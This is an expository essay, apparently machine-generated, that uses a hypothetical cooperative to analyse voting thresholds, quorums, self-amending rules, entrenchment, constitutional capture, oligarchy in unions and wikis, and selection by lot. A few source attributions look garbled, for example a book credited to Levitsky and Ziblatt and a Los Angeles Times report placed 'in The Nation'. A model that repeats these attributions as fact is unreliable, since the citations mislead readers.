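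McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, went further and argued that a simple majority protects the worst-off minority better than any other rule, because it gives that minority the best chance of overturning a bad decision. Suppose the cooperative splits into factions of 40, 40 and 20. With a threshold of 51, any two factions can win, so the smallest has as much to offer as the others. If the two large factions agree to rob it, it can offer one of them a better deal. The smallest faction does worst under a moderate supermajority, such as a threshold of 67, because neither large faction can reach 67 with its help. It regains its influence only when the threshold goes above 80, because then nothing can pass without it.

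McGann's argument depends on alliances being able to shift. When 51 of 100 members form a permanent bloc, the other 49 have nobody to bargain with, and a higher threshold would protect them. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged that their theory is also of little use in a society already divided into lasting camps, because it assumes that people choosing the rules cannot tell which side they will be on later.

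Buchanan and Tullock answered the complaint that high thresholds amount to minority rule by distinguishing the power to act from the power to block. Suppose 100 people on a hayride come to a fork, where 74 want to go right and 26 want to go left. If 75 must agree, the wagon stops. The 26 can keep it from going right, but they can't make it go left, and they are delayed like everybody else. Buchanan and Tullock also believed that a change worth making can always win unanimous support in the end, because those who gain can compensate those who lose. For example, a man who dislikes fish may agree to organise the fishing jointly if the others give him some cigarettes.

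This is a good answer when the change makes the group richer, because some of the gain is left over after compensation. It works badly against the committee. Ending the theft would give 95 members 10 units each and cost the five committee members 190 units each, a total of 950 units on each side. The committee would want at least 950 units to stop, which is everything the others would gain. The founders may have had good reason to choose a high threshold when nobody knew who would sit on the committee, but the same threshold helps the committee once it has begun to steal.

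Groups may have better ways to protect people than a high threshold for every decision. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt observe that supermajority rules for ordinary laws protect the interests of legislative minorities, though arguably not their rights. A rule that guarantees each member an equal share of the pool would protect the 49 from robbery without letting 34 people block repairs to the cooperative's roof.

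### How many objections should stop a leader

Many groups let a leader act first and allow members to object afterwards. *Endogenous political institutions* (Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi, 2004) treats the number of objections needed to stop a leader as the central choice in a constitution. A high number lets the leader push through useful reforms but also rob people, while a low number lets small groups block too much.

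Suppose the cooperative's committee might propose either a reform that benefits 80 members and hurts 20, or a plan to enrich the committee at the expense of the other 95 members. If everyone who would lose objects, any blocking number from 21 to 95 lets the reform through and stops the theft. In a more divided cooperative, a worthwhile reform might hurt 45 members, while 51 members plan to rob the other 49. Only a blocking number from 46 to 49 would then allow the reform and stop the theft, and the founders could hardly hope to choose one in that range in advance.

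The best degree of insulation in Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi's model depends on how polarised the society is, how much its reforms matter, how averse people are to risk, how well property is protected against seizure and whether the leader can compensate the losers. In the cooperative, a committee that could pay the 20 losers to withdraw their objections could carry out the reform even with a blocking number below 21. Members who greatly feared theft could therefore set a lower blocking number without giving up the reform.

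### Thresholds that survive a vote under themselves

Members may also disagree about the threshold itself. In *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson considered people who favour a lower threshold the more often they expect to support change. Barberà and Jackson called a threshold self-stable if no alternative could defeat it in a vote held under the existing threshold.

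If 60 members of the cooperative favour a threshold of 51 votes and 40 favour 67, both thresholds are self-stable. The 40 are too few to raise a threshold of 51. If the threshold is already 67, the 60 are too few to lower it, so the cooperative may permanently keep a rule that most of its members dislike. However, if 55 members favour 67, a threshold of 51 is not self-stable, because those 55 have enough votes to replace it.

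Some groups have no self-stable threshold. Suppose a group has 100 members, half of whom want decisions to need 30 votes and half 40, and everyone prefers a threshold closer to their own favourite. Any threshold from 30 to 40 can be changed, because at least one half wants to move it and has the 50 votes to do so. All 100 members would agree to replace a threshold below 30 or above 40. Barberà and Jackson showed that a group can always avoid this instability by setting a separate threshold for changes to the voting rule.

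### What happens when members stay at home

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone votes. In practice, a threshold usually applies to the votes cast, so a bloc's power depends on how many other people vote. If members cast T votes and a measure needs a share q of them, a bloc can pass the measure alone with qT votes and block it with just over (1 − q)T. These two numbers add up to about T for any q.

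| Votes cast | Threshold | Votes that pass a measure | Votes that block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | More than half | 51 | 50 |
| 100 | Two thirds | 67 | 34 |
| 20 | More than half | 11 | 10 |
| 20 | Two thirds | 14 | 7 |

(Exactly half the votes are enough to block a measure that needs more than half, since a tie defeats it.)

Each vote added to the threshold makes capture one vote harder and obstruction one vote easier. Higher turnout makes both harder. In a meeting of 20, moving from a simple majority to two thirds raises the number of votes needed for capture from 11 to 14, but lowers the number needed to block a measure from 10 to 7. If the cooperative kept the simple majority and persuaded ten more members to come, a bloc would need 16 votes to pass a measure and 15 to block one. Founders who worry about small factions may do more good by making meetings short and easy to attend than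 by raising the threshold.

The same trade-off applies when organised newcomers join just before a vote. To pass a proposal against the opposition of 40 regular voters, they would need 41 people under a simple majority rule and 80 under a two-thirds rule. But under the two-thirds rule, 21 newcomers could block anything the regulars wanted to do.

A group can avoid capture at a thinly attended meeting by setting the threshold as a share of all its members. If a measure needs 67 votes from a membership of 100, 14 people can never pass it, but absence has the same effect as a vote against. With 70 members present, four can block it, and with 66 present, nothing can pass. Alexander Hamilton complained of this problem in *Federalist 22* (1787). The American Congress of the time needed the votes of nine of the thirteen states for important decisions, so when a few states failed to attend, a single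 vote could stop it, as in a Polish diet.

A quorum, which is a minimum attendance for a valid vote, is meant to discourage absence, but it can give a motion's opponents a reason to stay away. Suppose the cooperative requires 50 members to vote, and 60 would come, of whom 40 support a motion and 20 oppose it. The motion passes by 40 to 20 if the opponents vote, but it fails if they stay at home, because only 40 people have voted. The cooperative could avoid this by requiring a majority and at least 35 votes in favour, since the opponents would then gain nothing by staying away.

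### The Polish veto

The diet Hamilton had in mind was the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, which worked by unanimity. Under the *liberum veto*, or free veto, one deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. In 1652, the deputy Władysław Siciński refused to let a session run past its time limit, and his colleagues accepted that his objection had ended it. Other deputies later did the same. Of the roughly 150 parliaments held between 1573 and 1763, about a third passed no laws, and in the thirty-year reign of Augustus III only one parliament passed any.

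Rich nobles and foreign governments paid deputies to use the veto, and unanimity exposes any group with outside enemies to the same danger. In the cooperative, each member loses 20 units when a round fails, and the whole membership loses 2,000. If every member must sign before the round can start, a rival can inflict that loss by paying one member slightly more than 20. With a two-thirds rule, the rival would have to keep 34 members from agreeing. Rae quotes Hamilton making a similar point about alliances, that a foreign ally that wanted a war to continue could more easily use bribes to prevent peace if peace required more than a majority.

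The Commonwealth abolished the veto in its constitution of May 1791, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country between them. Many historians doubt that the veto explains as much of the collapse as the traditional account claims, which makes it a main cause. Parliament had worked by consensus for generations before 1652, with dissenters usually giving way after persuasion, and some of the later sessions failed because they ran out of time. Deputies who broke up sessions often had powerful patrons, who could obstruct parliament in other ways. The Commonwealth had also been through ruinous wars, and it kept a small army among much stronger neighbours. Russia had an interest in its weakness and in 1768 made itself the guarantor of the veto.

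The nobles could also avoid the veto by forming a confederation, a sworn league under which parliament decided by majority. The parliament that met in 1773 to approve the first partition of the country sat as a confederation, so that no single deputy could stop it. Foreign troops were in Warsaw, and obtaining a majority was easier for the partitioning powers than silencing every opponent would have been.

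## Deciding which rules can be changed, and how

Any group that lets its members change their rules has to decide whether they can also change the rule for making changes, and how many votes that takes. If changes are too easy, a bare majority can remove every protection the founders wrote, but if they are too hard, the members may have to live with a mistake or break their own rules to correct it. When the Polish parliament abolished the *liberum veto* in 1791, it was sitting as a confederation, where the veto did not apply. In an ordinary session, a single deputy could have blocked the change.

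### Whether a rule can authorise its own replacement

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that a rule for changing rules cannot lawfully change itself. *Self-Application*, a chapter of the American philosopher Peter Suber's 1990 book on the subject, sets out Ross's argument as a deduction. Suppose the cooperative of 100 members needs 67 votes to change a rule, and 70 members vote to lower that number to 51. The deduction then runs as follows.

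1. A rule change is valid if at least 67 members vote for it, and only then.
2. At least 67 members have voted for the new amendment rule.
3. The new amendment rule is therefore valid, so a rule change is valid if at least 51 members vote for it, and only then.

A change with 60 votes would be invalid under the first line and valid under the third, so the two lines contradict each other. A conclusion that contradicts consistent premises cannot follow from them. If law changes only by valid deduction, as Ross assumed, the members cannot lawfully use their amendment rule to replace that same rule.

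Most people reply that the old and new rules are never in force at the same time. Ross answered that the new rule gets all its authority from the old one, so anyone who drops the old rule on reaching the conclusion also drops the premise that supported it. He instead proposed an unwritten, unchangeable rule above the constitution, under which people must obey the existing authority until it names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. Suber, in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, found no reason to believe in this rule except that it would remove the contradiction.

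Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, agreed with Ross that the contradiction is real, but denied that law changes by deduction. Drawing on the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, he argued that a new rule becomes law when the people and officials of a system accept it and act on it, even if adopting it involves a contradiction. He pointed out that 47 of the 50 American states had amended their own amendment clauses and that no court had struck down any of these changes. He also thought that Ross's view would rule out all valid law, because if every valid rule had to follow from an earlier valid rule, the chain could never start.

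Suber excuses the contradiction but does not remove it, so the logical objection remains. A follower of Ross could object that acceptance explains why people obey the new rule but not what entitled anyone to make it. If rules rest on acceptance, founders also cannot guarantee that a clause will stay unalterable, because it does so only as long as members treat it that way. Nor does the theory specify how much acceptance a change needs, so it does not settle whether a change is valid when 51 members accept it and 49 do not.

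### How players change the rules of Nomic

Suber invented the game *Nomic* in 1982 to show how a rule for changing rules can apply to itself. The game starts with 16 "immutable" rules, numbered 101 to 116, and 13 "mutable" rules, numbered 201 to 213. Players can change any of them, but they have to make an immutable rule mutable before they can amend it.

On each turn, a player proposes one rule change, everyone votes on it, and the player throws a die for points. At first a change needs a unanimous vote. If nobody has amended that requirement by the end of the second round of turns, it drops automatically to a simple majority. With five players, the first ten proposals therefore need five votes each, and later ones need three. From then on, players who vote against a successful proposal receive ten points each as some compensation for losing. The copy of the rules in FOLDOC, an online dictionary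 of computing, has no automatic drop, so its players need unanimity until they all agree to change that requirement.

Suppose that after the drop, three of the five players want to take the vote away from the other two. Rule 105, which gives every player a vote, is immutable. To change it, the three would first have to convert it into a mutable rule, and rule 109 requires a unanimous vote for that, so either of the other two can refuse. If the three instead passed a new mutable rule that contradicted rule 105, rule 110 would make it void. They also cannot weaken rule 109 by themselves, because it is immutable too and converting it takes the same unanimous vote.

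One gap in the protection is that a player who agrees to convert a rule, even for a small correction, gives up her veto over later changes to it. If all five players agree to convert rule 105 to correct its wording, for example, it becomes an ordinary rule, and on the next turn three of them can rewrite it as they like.

Rule 109 also requires a unanimous vote only for making an immutable rule mutable. In a five-player game, three players can make a mutable rule immutable, but all five must agree to change it back. A temporary majority could pass a rule giving itself extra points on every turn, then make that rule immutable. A group that borrows Nomic's design should require as many votes to make a rule immutable as to make it mutable again.

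### Expelling 49 members in two votes

The founders of the cooperative want to protect members from expulsion, so they require 75 votes to expel anyone. They also let 51 votes change any rule. A bloc of 51 cannot expel its opponents directly, but it can vote to lower the expulsion threshold to 51 and then expel the other 49, perhaps at the same meeting.

If the cooperative has saved 5,000 units, expelling members raises each remaining member's share from 50 units to 98. The bloc gains nothing from later rounds, since each contributor still gets 30 units. The temptation to expel people therefore grows with the group's savings.

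How well a voting requirement protects members depends on the lowest number of votes needed by any route to the same result. If one clause requires 75 votes but another route requires only 51, the 75-vote clause doesn't protect members from a majority that knows about the other route.

Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, used this route in 2010, after it and its ally won about 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats in parliament. As Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele describe in *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (2012), two thirds of the members could amend the constitution, but a clause of 1995 required four fifths to approve the procedure for writing a new one. Because the four-fifths requirement did not cover changes to the clause itself, the new majority repealed the clause by a two-thirds vote. It adopted a new constitution the next year without the opposition's support.

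The text of the United States Constitution has a similar gap. It forbids any amendment that would deprive a state of its equal vote in the Senate without the state's consent. Suber points out in *Paradox of Self-Amendment* that the text does not expressly protect this prohibition from amendment. Most commentators read the protection into it, since the prohibition would otherwise be pointless. A small group without constitutional lawyers would do better to write such a protection into its rules.

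The fix is to make the clause cover itself, which Suber calls self-entrenchment. *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* gives the model wording "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended". The cooperative could adopt a milder version that requires 75 votes both to expel a member and to change the expulsion clause. The bloc of 51 would then be 24 votes short of doing either. South Africa's 1996 constitution protects its founding values in the same way. Amending them requires the support of 75 per cent of the members of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces, and so does amending the subsection that sets this requirement.

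The founders would also have to check every other route. If 51 votes can suspend a member's right to vote or raise one member's subscription to 1,000 units, the bloc does not need to expel anyone. If the cooperative has two procedures for changing rules, such as a ballot and a special convention, a bloc can use one to weaken the other. Suber calls alternating between them the "see-saw method".

### When nobody can correct a mistake

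A self-entrenched clause also protects its own errors. Suppose the founders wrote "75 members" when they meant three quarters of the membership. If the bloc of 51 can admit new members by a simple majority, it needs only 24 recruits to reach 75 votes, whereas it would need 96 to make up three quarters of the enlarged group. If the membership instead falls to 70, the group cannot expel a thief, and it cannot correct the clause even if all 70 members want to.

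Founders may not be able to make the expulsion clause permanent. Hart distinguished a "continuing" power, which can make any rule except one that permanently limits the power itself, from a "self-embracing" power, which can permanently limit itself. If the members' power over their rules is continuing, a vote never to change the clause cannot bind a later meeting. Suber held that later members can undo the clause in either case, provided that they and their officers accept the result. He thought it undemocratic for one generation to bind the next, but conceded in *Paradox of Self-Amendment* that ignoring people who plainly voted for an unchangeable rule is arguably just as undemocratic.

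The 70 members could follow the faulty clause or ignore it. *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change* (Muthoo and Shepsle, 2017) describes how two legislatures broke their rules to escape obstruction. In 1881, after Irish members had held up the House of Commons for a long time, Speaker Brand cut off debate and called a vote that the rules did not allow. In 1890, minority members of the American House of Representatives were refusing to answer when their names were called, so that the House would lack a quorum. Speaker Reed counted them as present. Majorities supported both Speakers and soon changed the rules to permit what the two men had done.

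Suber would call this an example of acceptance. But Muthoo and Shepsle's other examples include Julius Caesar, who marched his army into Rome, filled the Senate with followers and had it name him dictator. When a group gets used to breaking rules for good causes, it becomes harder to object when someone breaks them for a bad one.

Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, a single state could block an amendment, because amendments needed the approval of Congress and all thirteen state legislatures. Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax, so in 1781 it proposed a 5 per cent duty on imports to pay war debts. Rhode Island refused in 1782, and Virginia then withdrew its consent. In 1783, Congress tried again with a duty limited to 25 years. By 1786, New York, which collected large customs revenues at its own port, was the only state still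 blocking the duty, and it would agree only on conditions that Congress rejected.

The convention of 1787 bypassed the unanimity rule by writing a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it. Claus (2025), in *The Law of Constitutional Capture*, calls this a revolutionary departure from the existing rules for amendment, and leading opponents at the time condemned it for that reason. It succeeded because Americans began to hold elections and govern under the new text, and increasingly expected others to do the same. Rhode Island joined in 1790. For several years the unanimity rule had protected Rhode Island and New York from a tax they did not want, but the other states eventually changed the rules without waiting for everyone's consent.

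### What national constitutions show

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, is the largest study of how long constitutions last. It covers national constitutions from 1789 onwards and finds that a typical one lasts only about 19 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were detailed, if a wide range of groups had a part in them, and if people could amend them without great difficulty. When a constitution is hard to amend, people who want a change have more reason to replace the whole thing.

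This is a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways. A constitution's survival also does not show that it is good, because a ruler who has captured it may see no need to replace it.

The formal threshold for amendments also appears to matter less than founders might expect. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Ginsburg and Melton found that the formal difficulty of amendment poorly predicted how often countries amended their constitutions. "Amendment culture", which they measured by how often a country had amended its previous constitution, predicted it better.

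One reason may be that the same threshold can be hard to meet in one country and easy in another. A two-thirds requirement is a serious obstacle in a parliament of five equal parties but was no obstacle for Fidesz. People may also propose only the amendments they expect to pass, or persuade a court to reinterpret the old text. The two studies are compatible if constitutions benefit from people's readiness to repair them and the formal rule has only a small effect on that readiness.

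These findings may not fully apply to small groups. A cooperative has no supreme court that could reinterpret its rules, so its written thresholds may be harder to get around than a state's. Its members can also dissolve it and start another, which is much harder for the citizens of a state.

### How leaders capture a constitution lawfully

High thresholds for amending rules offer less protection if a faction can get what it wants without an amendment. Claus describes constitutional capture as leaders using a government's legal powers to take control of its institutions while leaving the outward forms in place. Each step is usually small and technical, such as a change to how judges are appointed, so opponents have no single outrage to rally against, and officials who would refuse to help with a coup carry out the orders because they look lawful.

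The fastest case was Germany in March 1933. The Weimar constitution let parliament amend it by a two-thirds vote, and the Nazis used that power to pass an enabling law. The law let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament's approval, even ones that departed from the constitution, so a single use of the amendment rule made the constitution's other protections worthless. The vote was lawful only in form, because the Nazis had arrested or shut out the Communist deputies and stationed armed men at the vote.

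Claus adopts the legal scholar David Landau's point that blocking one route often leaves others open. A leader who wants immunity from prosecution can seek a constitutional amendment, pass an ordinary law, appoint judges who will find immunity in the existing text, or take such cases away from the courts. The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller adds a case that no amendment rule can prevent, in which a leader ignores the constitution and faces no consequences.

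The economist Friedrich Hayek hoped to block many routes to capture with a single "basic clause", under which the government could coerce people only by general rules that apply to everyone equally. In the cooperative, such a clause would forbid the bloc from raising subscriptions only for its 49 opponents. But somebody has to decide which rules are general. A fee on members who live more than a mile away looks general, but it may fall on exactly those 49. Jerram, in *Democratic Capture by Sectional Interests* (2026), argues that even Hayek's whole model constitution would not keep organised interests out.

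Protected clauses can still be useful. Claus mostly discusses countries where capture succeeded or is well advanced, and such cases cannot show how often a rule stopped it. In Colombia, Álvaro Uribe's supporters tried to let him run for a third term as president, but the constitutional court blocked the attempt in 2010 and he left office. Closing one route also delays a faction, and may force it to do something that its opponents can recognise as an attempt at capture.

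### Tiers, expiry dates, repeated votes and emergency limits

Founders can protect a group's rules without making all of them equally hard to change.

| Device | What it permits | What it prevents | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers of difficulty | Quick changes to routine rules | A bare majority rewriting basic rights | An easier rule leads to the same result |
| Sunset clauses | Trying out a rule | A bad rule surviving through inertia | The people who gain from the rule control its renewal |
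| Repeated votes | Any change with lasting support | Surprise votes and brief enthusiasms | A bloc stays together |
| Emergency limits | Fast action in a crisis | Leaders making temporary powers permanent | Leaders ignore the limits or control the vote to extend |

Nomic has two tiers of rules, but Suber imagined a system in which changing some rules would take a unanimous vote, others 90 per cent, others 80, and so on. He added that when two rules conflict, the one that is harder to change must always prevail. Otherwise a simple majority could undo the basic rules by passing new ones that contradict them. In Agora Nomic, a long-running online version of the game, each rule has a "power" between 0.1 and 4.0.

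In *Tiered Constitutional Design* (2018), Rosalind Dixon and Landau recommend tiers to protect the clauses that would-be autocrats are most likely to attack while leaving the rest of a constitution flexible. The cooperative might put expulsion, voting rights, equal shares and the amendment rule in a top tier that needs three quarters of the members to change, and let 51 votes change everything else. Choosing the right clauses in advance is difficult. If the founders put too few in the top tier, a faction can get what it wants by changing other rules, and if they put in too many, 26 members can block repairs to half the rulebook.

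A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless members renew it. Suber's *Amendment by Sunset Clause* counts this as a form of amendment, since repealing a rule changes the rules. In a 1789 letter, Thomas Jefferson calculated that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, so that no generation would bind the next. Coincidentally, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions last about that long.

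An expiry date lets a minority end a rule instead of preserving it. In a group of 100 where changing a rule takes 67 votes, 34 members can keep an ordinary rule in place against everyone else. If the rule expires unless 67 members vote to renew it, 34 members can end it. This helps against a committee that has begun to steal, because its powers lapse unless it can win 67 votes. But if the fine for not contributing lapses as well, members may stop contributing. Allowing renewal by a simple majority makes it less likely that the fine will lapse by accident, and the committee still has to win a new vote to keep its powers.

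Under a repeated-vote rule, a majority has to last but doesn't have to grow. Sweden's parliament can change the constitution by simple majorities, but it has to pass the same text twice, with a general election in between. Suppose a faction has a 30 per cent chance of slipping a proposal through a thinly attended meeting of the cooperative. If it has to succeed at two meetings, and the chances are independent, its chance falls to 9 per cent. A popular proposal with a 90 per cent chance at each meeting would still pass 81 per cent of the time. The gap between the two proposals should be wider in practice, since opponents alerted by the first vote are more likely to turn up for the second. A committed bloc of 51 would win both times, so repeated votes suit groups that fear surprise more than a permanent majority.

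Emergencies create pressure to drop all these precautions. If a storm damages the cooperative's buildings, the committee may need to spend money before 51 people can meet. Bruce Ackerman, an American legal scholar, proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that each extension of emergency powers should need a larger majority, rising to 80 per cent. South Africa's constitution has a milder rule, under which a state of emergency lasts up to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority, and each later one needs 60 per cent. In the cooperative, Ackerman's final threshold would let 21 members end the committee's special powers by refusing an extension, with the risk that they do so before the storm damage is repaired.

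A time limit works only while the people who vote on renewal are free to refuse. The German enabling law of 1933 was due to expire after four years. By 1937 the Nazis had banned every other party, and their own parliament renewed the law. The postwar German constitution deals with this danger more directly. If parliament cannot meet during a war, a smaller emergency committee can legislate, but it cannot amend the constitution. The cooperative could likewise let its committee spend money in an emergency but forbid it to change any rule about who votes, how many votes a decision needs or when its special powers end.

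## Filling offices and checking the people who hold them

Officers can become hard to remove even if they never change a rule. Michels gave most weight to their skill. *Union Democracy* (Strauss, 1991), a review of research on trade unions, adds more everyday advantages. Union officers usually control the newspaper and can keep critics out of it. They appoint the staff who deal with members, and they can campaign almost full-time while their challengers are at work. In one of Strauss's semi-fictional examples, a construction branch's business agent negotiates contracts, calls strikes, appoints the shop stewards and decides who gets which job, so members who oppose him may be risking their income.

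Officers who set the agenda can sometimes choose the result of a fair vote. Suppose the cooperative has enough money for only one of a roof, a boiler or a bonus. Of its 100 members, 34 rank them in that order, 33 prefer the boiler, then the bonus, then the roof, and 33 prefer the bonus, then the roof, then the boiler. The roof beats the boiler by 67 votes to 33, the boiler beats the bonus by 67 to 33, and the bonus beats the roof by 66 to 34. If the committee wants the bonus, it can hold the vote between the roof and the boiler first, then put the winner against the bonus. It could get either of the other two by changing the order of the votes.

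### Testing the iron law on 683 wikis

It should be hard for an oligarchy to form on a wiki, because a wiki can easily appoint any number of administrators. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, tested Michels's law on 683 wikis from the largest 1 per cent at Wikia, following each one week by week until April 2010.

Shaw and Hill measured whether a wiki appointed a new administrator in a given week, how much administrators edited the pages on rules and policy, and how often administrators removed the work of experienced contributors. They took these removals as a sign that the two groups wanted different things. To exclude spammers, they counted people as experienced only if at least five of their edits had survived and others had removed no more than a quarter of their work.

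All three measures moved in the direction Michels would have predicted. Take a wiki that grows from 100 contributors to 800 while its age, activity and number of administrators stay the same. According to Shaw and Hill's coefficients, its odds of appointing an administrator in any week fall by about a third. Administrators' edits to the policy pages rise by about 5 per cent, and their removals of experienced contributors' work rise by about 10 per cent. (The article's text gives far larger effects for the last two, 3 and 5 per cent for every 1 per cent of growth, but the coefficients in its results table are 0.025 and 0.045, which imply about a hundredth of that.)

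Appointments fall substantially, but the other two changes are small. On a typical wiki they amount to fractions of an edit per week, and Shaw and Hill concede that members might not feel them as a stark shift into oligarchy. An administrator may also be right to remove an experienced editor's work. The study is therefore better evidence that early leaders keep their posts than that they use those posts for their own benefit.

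Written rules show less inequality. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) examined the formal rules of Apache Software Foundation projects, where volunteers write free software. More rules applied to ordinary participants than to administrators, but those rules were no more restrictive. This finding does not show how the rules are applied by administrators, who can enforce an even-handed rule mostly against their critics.

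### The printers' union that kept two parties

The best-known exception to Michels's law is the International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union with two lasting political parties that competed for its offices. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described it in *Union Democracy* (1956). Lipset (1988) recalled that he had thought Michels best explained why social reform movements so often betrayed their aims once in power. The union seemed to contradict Michels, so Lipset and his colleagues surveyed 434 of its printers in New York, along with shop chairmen and the leaders of both parties.

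They found many causes. Printers were skilled and educated, and spent much of their free time together, so they could organise without the officers' help. Local branches had a good deal of independence. Officers earned hardly more than members, so one who lost an election could go back to printing without much loss. AcaWiki's *Union democracy*, a summary of the book, points out that the analysis mostly compares two factors at a time. A rule-writer cannot learn from that analysis how much each factor mattered, or whether the parties would have survived without the printers' unusual trade.

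*Union Democracy Reexamined* (Levi, Olson and colleagues, 2008) cites a 1989 study by Stratton, which concluded that this union too had drifted towards oligarchy. By then the union no longer existed independently. Computers had destroyed much of the printers' work, and in 1986 they voted by more than four to one to join a union dominated by telephone employees, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1986). The union might have lost its political parties because the trade was dying, rather than for the reasons Michels gave, but Levi and colleagues think its democracy began to decline before the industry disappeared.

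Levi and colleagues offer a second exception, the West Coast dockworkers' union in the United States, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union. It has no standing parties, but its members vote directly on contracts and strikes and can easily recall their leaders. After a strike in 1934, the union won control of the hiring halls, where it divides the available hours evenly. Members also meet in the halls every day and talk politics. In Strauss's construction branch, by contrast, the power to hand out jobs strengthens one man. Levi and colleagues judge that the dockworkers' union stayed democratic even after shipping containers transformed the work and reduced its membership.

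Yet the dockworkers' first president, Harry Bridges, held office for 40 years. His tenure would support Michels if oligarchy were measured by how rarely officers change. Levi and colleagues instead look for cases in which members defeat their leaders on policy. Strauss notes that officers who win unopposed may be autocrats or may be doing what members want.

The sociologist Darcy Leach complained in *The Iron Law of What Again?* (2005) that Michels never clearly defined oligarchy or specified what would prove him wrong. The printers came close to refuting him in 1956 if one lasting exception is enough. But if the law means only that every democratic group decays eventually, no surviving group can refute it, because it might still decay later. Strauss's test is whether members can oppose their leaders without suffering serious consequences. This is more useful to someone writing rules, because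 a group can investigate it while its leaders are still in office.

### Filling ten seats by election or by lot

Suppose the cooperative expands its committee to ten seats. Each member can vote for ten candidates, and the ten with the most votes win. Only 39 members vote, including a bloc of 20. If the bloc nominates ten candidates and votes for all of them, each gets 20 votes. No other candidate can get more than 19, so the bloc, a fifth of the membership, fills every seat.

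The way the cooperative counts votes is part of the problem. If it gave out seats in proportion to votes, the 20 and the 19 would get five seats each, though the bloc would still have half the committee.

If the cooperative drew the ten names at random from all 100 members, the bloc would get two seats on average. Its chance of getting exactly k seats is

C(20, k) × C(80, 10 − k) / C(100, 10),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r people from n. Adding up the chances for six to ten seats gives about 0.4 per cent.

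| Members in the bloc | Average number of seats | Chance of six or more seats |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 30 | 3 | 3.9% |
| 40 | 4 | 15% |
| 50 | 5 | 37% |

Selection by lot therefore protects a group against small, organised factions much better than against large ones. The protection also depends on who goes into the draw. If the cooperative draws only from volunteers, and the volunteers are the same 39 people who would have voted, the bloc's chance of a majority rises from 0.4 to 39 per cent. A group that relies on the lot has to get ordinary members to serve, by paying them or by making service a duty.

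Random selection also gives the group less skilled officers. If only five of the 100 members can keep accounts, 58 per cent of committees will have nobody who can. Members can instead elect a competent treasurer, and a treasurer who wants to be re-elected has a reason to do well. Someone drawn by lot for a single term has less to gain by working hard.

Replacing all ten people at once would leave the new committee with no experience. The cooperative could instead draw five members each round to serve for two rounds. Half the committee would then always have a round's experience, and the bloc's chance of a majority at any given time would still be 0.4 per cent.

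### Rotation, term limits and recall

Under a rota, members take turns in a fixed order, so with ten seats each member of the cooperative serves every tenth round. Members don't have to campaign for a seat and can't hold one indefinitely. But a bloc that can see the rota knows in advance when its members will hold most of the seats, and can save its proposals for that round. Shuffling the order each time the rota starts again makes this harder.

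Term limits leave the choice to the voters but force them to choose somebody new. They stop one person from treating an office as his property, which Michels feared, but a well-organised bloc can still replace one loyal member with another. Officers who leave just as they have learned the job may also lose control to people who stay. John Carey and colleagues surveyed legislators for *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006) and found that term limits in American states shifted power towards governors and civil servants. Students' unions have a similar problem even without term limits, because between a quarter and a half of their members leave each year. Titus Gregory argued in *Solidarity for Their Own Good* (2010) that elected student leaders come to depend on permanent staff for knowledge of how things work.

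Recall lets members remove an officer before the term ends, but someone has to organise it. Requiring few signatures makes this easier, but it also makes it easier to harass an honest officer. If removal needs only a simple majority and 40 people vote, 21 can remove any officer. The cooperative could let 15 signatures force a vote but require at least 35 votes for removal, so that a small bloc could raise a complaint but not dismiss the treasurer by itself.

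### How Athens filled and checked its offices

Classical Athens is the best-documented community to have filled most of its offices by lot. Much of the evidence comes from the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise written in Aristotle's school in the late fourth century BC. A Council of 500 prepared the agenda for the Assembly, where citizens debated and voted. Every year, each of the ten tribes supplied 50 councillors, drawn by lot from citizens over 30 who volunteered.

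No one could serve on the Council more than twice in his life. Over 30 years, its 15,000 one-year terms therefore required at least 7,500 different men, from a citizen body that historians often put at around 30,000. The 50 councillors from each tribe ran daily business for a tenth of the year. They drew a new chairman by lot every day, so a faction could hardly bribe him in advance, and nobody could hold the post twice.

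The Athenians did not trust the lot to produce honest officials. They questioned each man about his eligibility and conduct before he took office. Ten times a year, the Assembly voted on whether officials were doing their jobs well, and it could send any who lost the vote to trial. Because these votes happened automatically, nobody had to organise a recall. When officials left office, auditors drawn by lot examined their accounts, and any citizen could bring a complaint.

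For some jobs the Athenians wanted experience more than equality. They elected their generals, who could be re-elected any number of times, and Pericles held the post 15 years in a row. By the time of the treatise they also elected the treasurer of military funds, the managers of the festival fund and the superintendent of the water supply.

This system did not protect Athens from every kind of capture. Skilled speakers could lead the Assembly without holding any office. In 411 BC, during a war and a campaign of intimidation, the Assembly itself voted to hand power to 400 men. They went to the council chamber with armed supporters, paid the councillors for the rest of their term and sent them home. The Athenians restored democracy within about a year, and again in 403 after a second, Sparta-backed oligarchy. Democracy then lasted until Macedon ended it in 322. Women, slaves and resident foreigners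 could never take part, so Athens shows that selection by lot can work among several thousand privileged equals, still far more people than Michels thought possible.

### Ostrom's eight design principles

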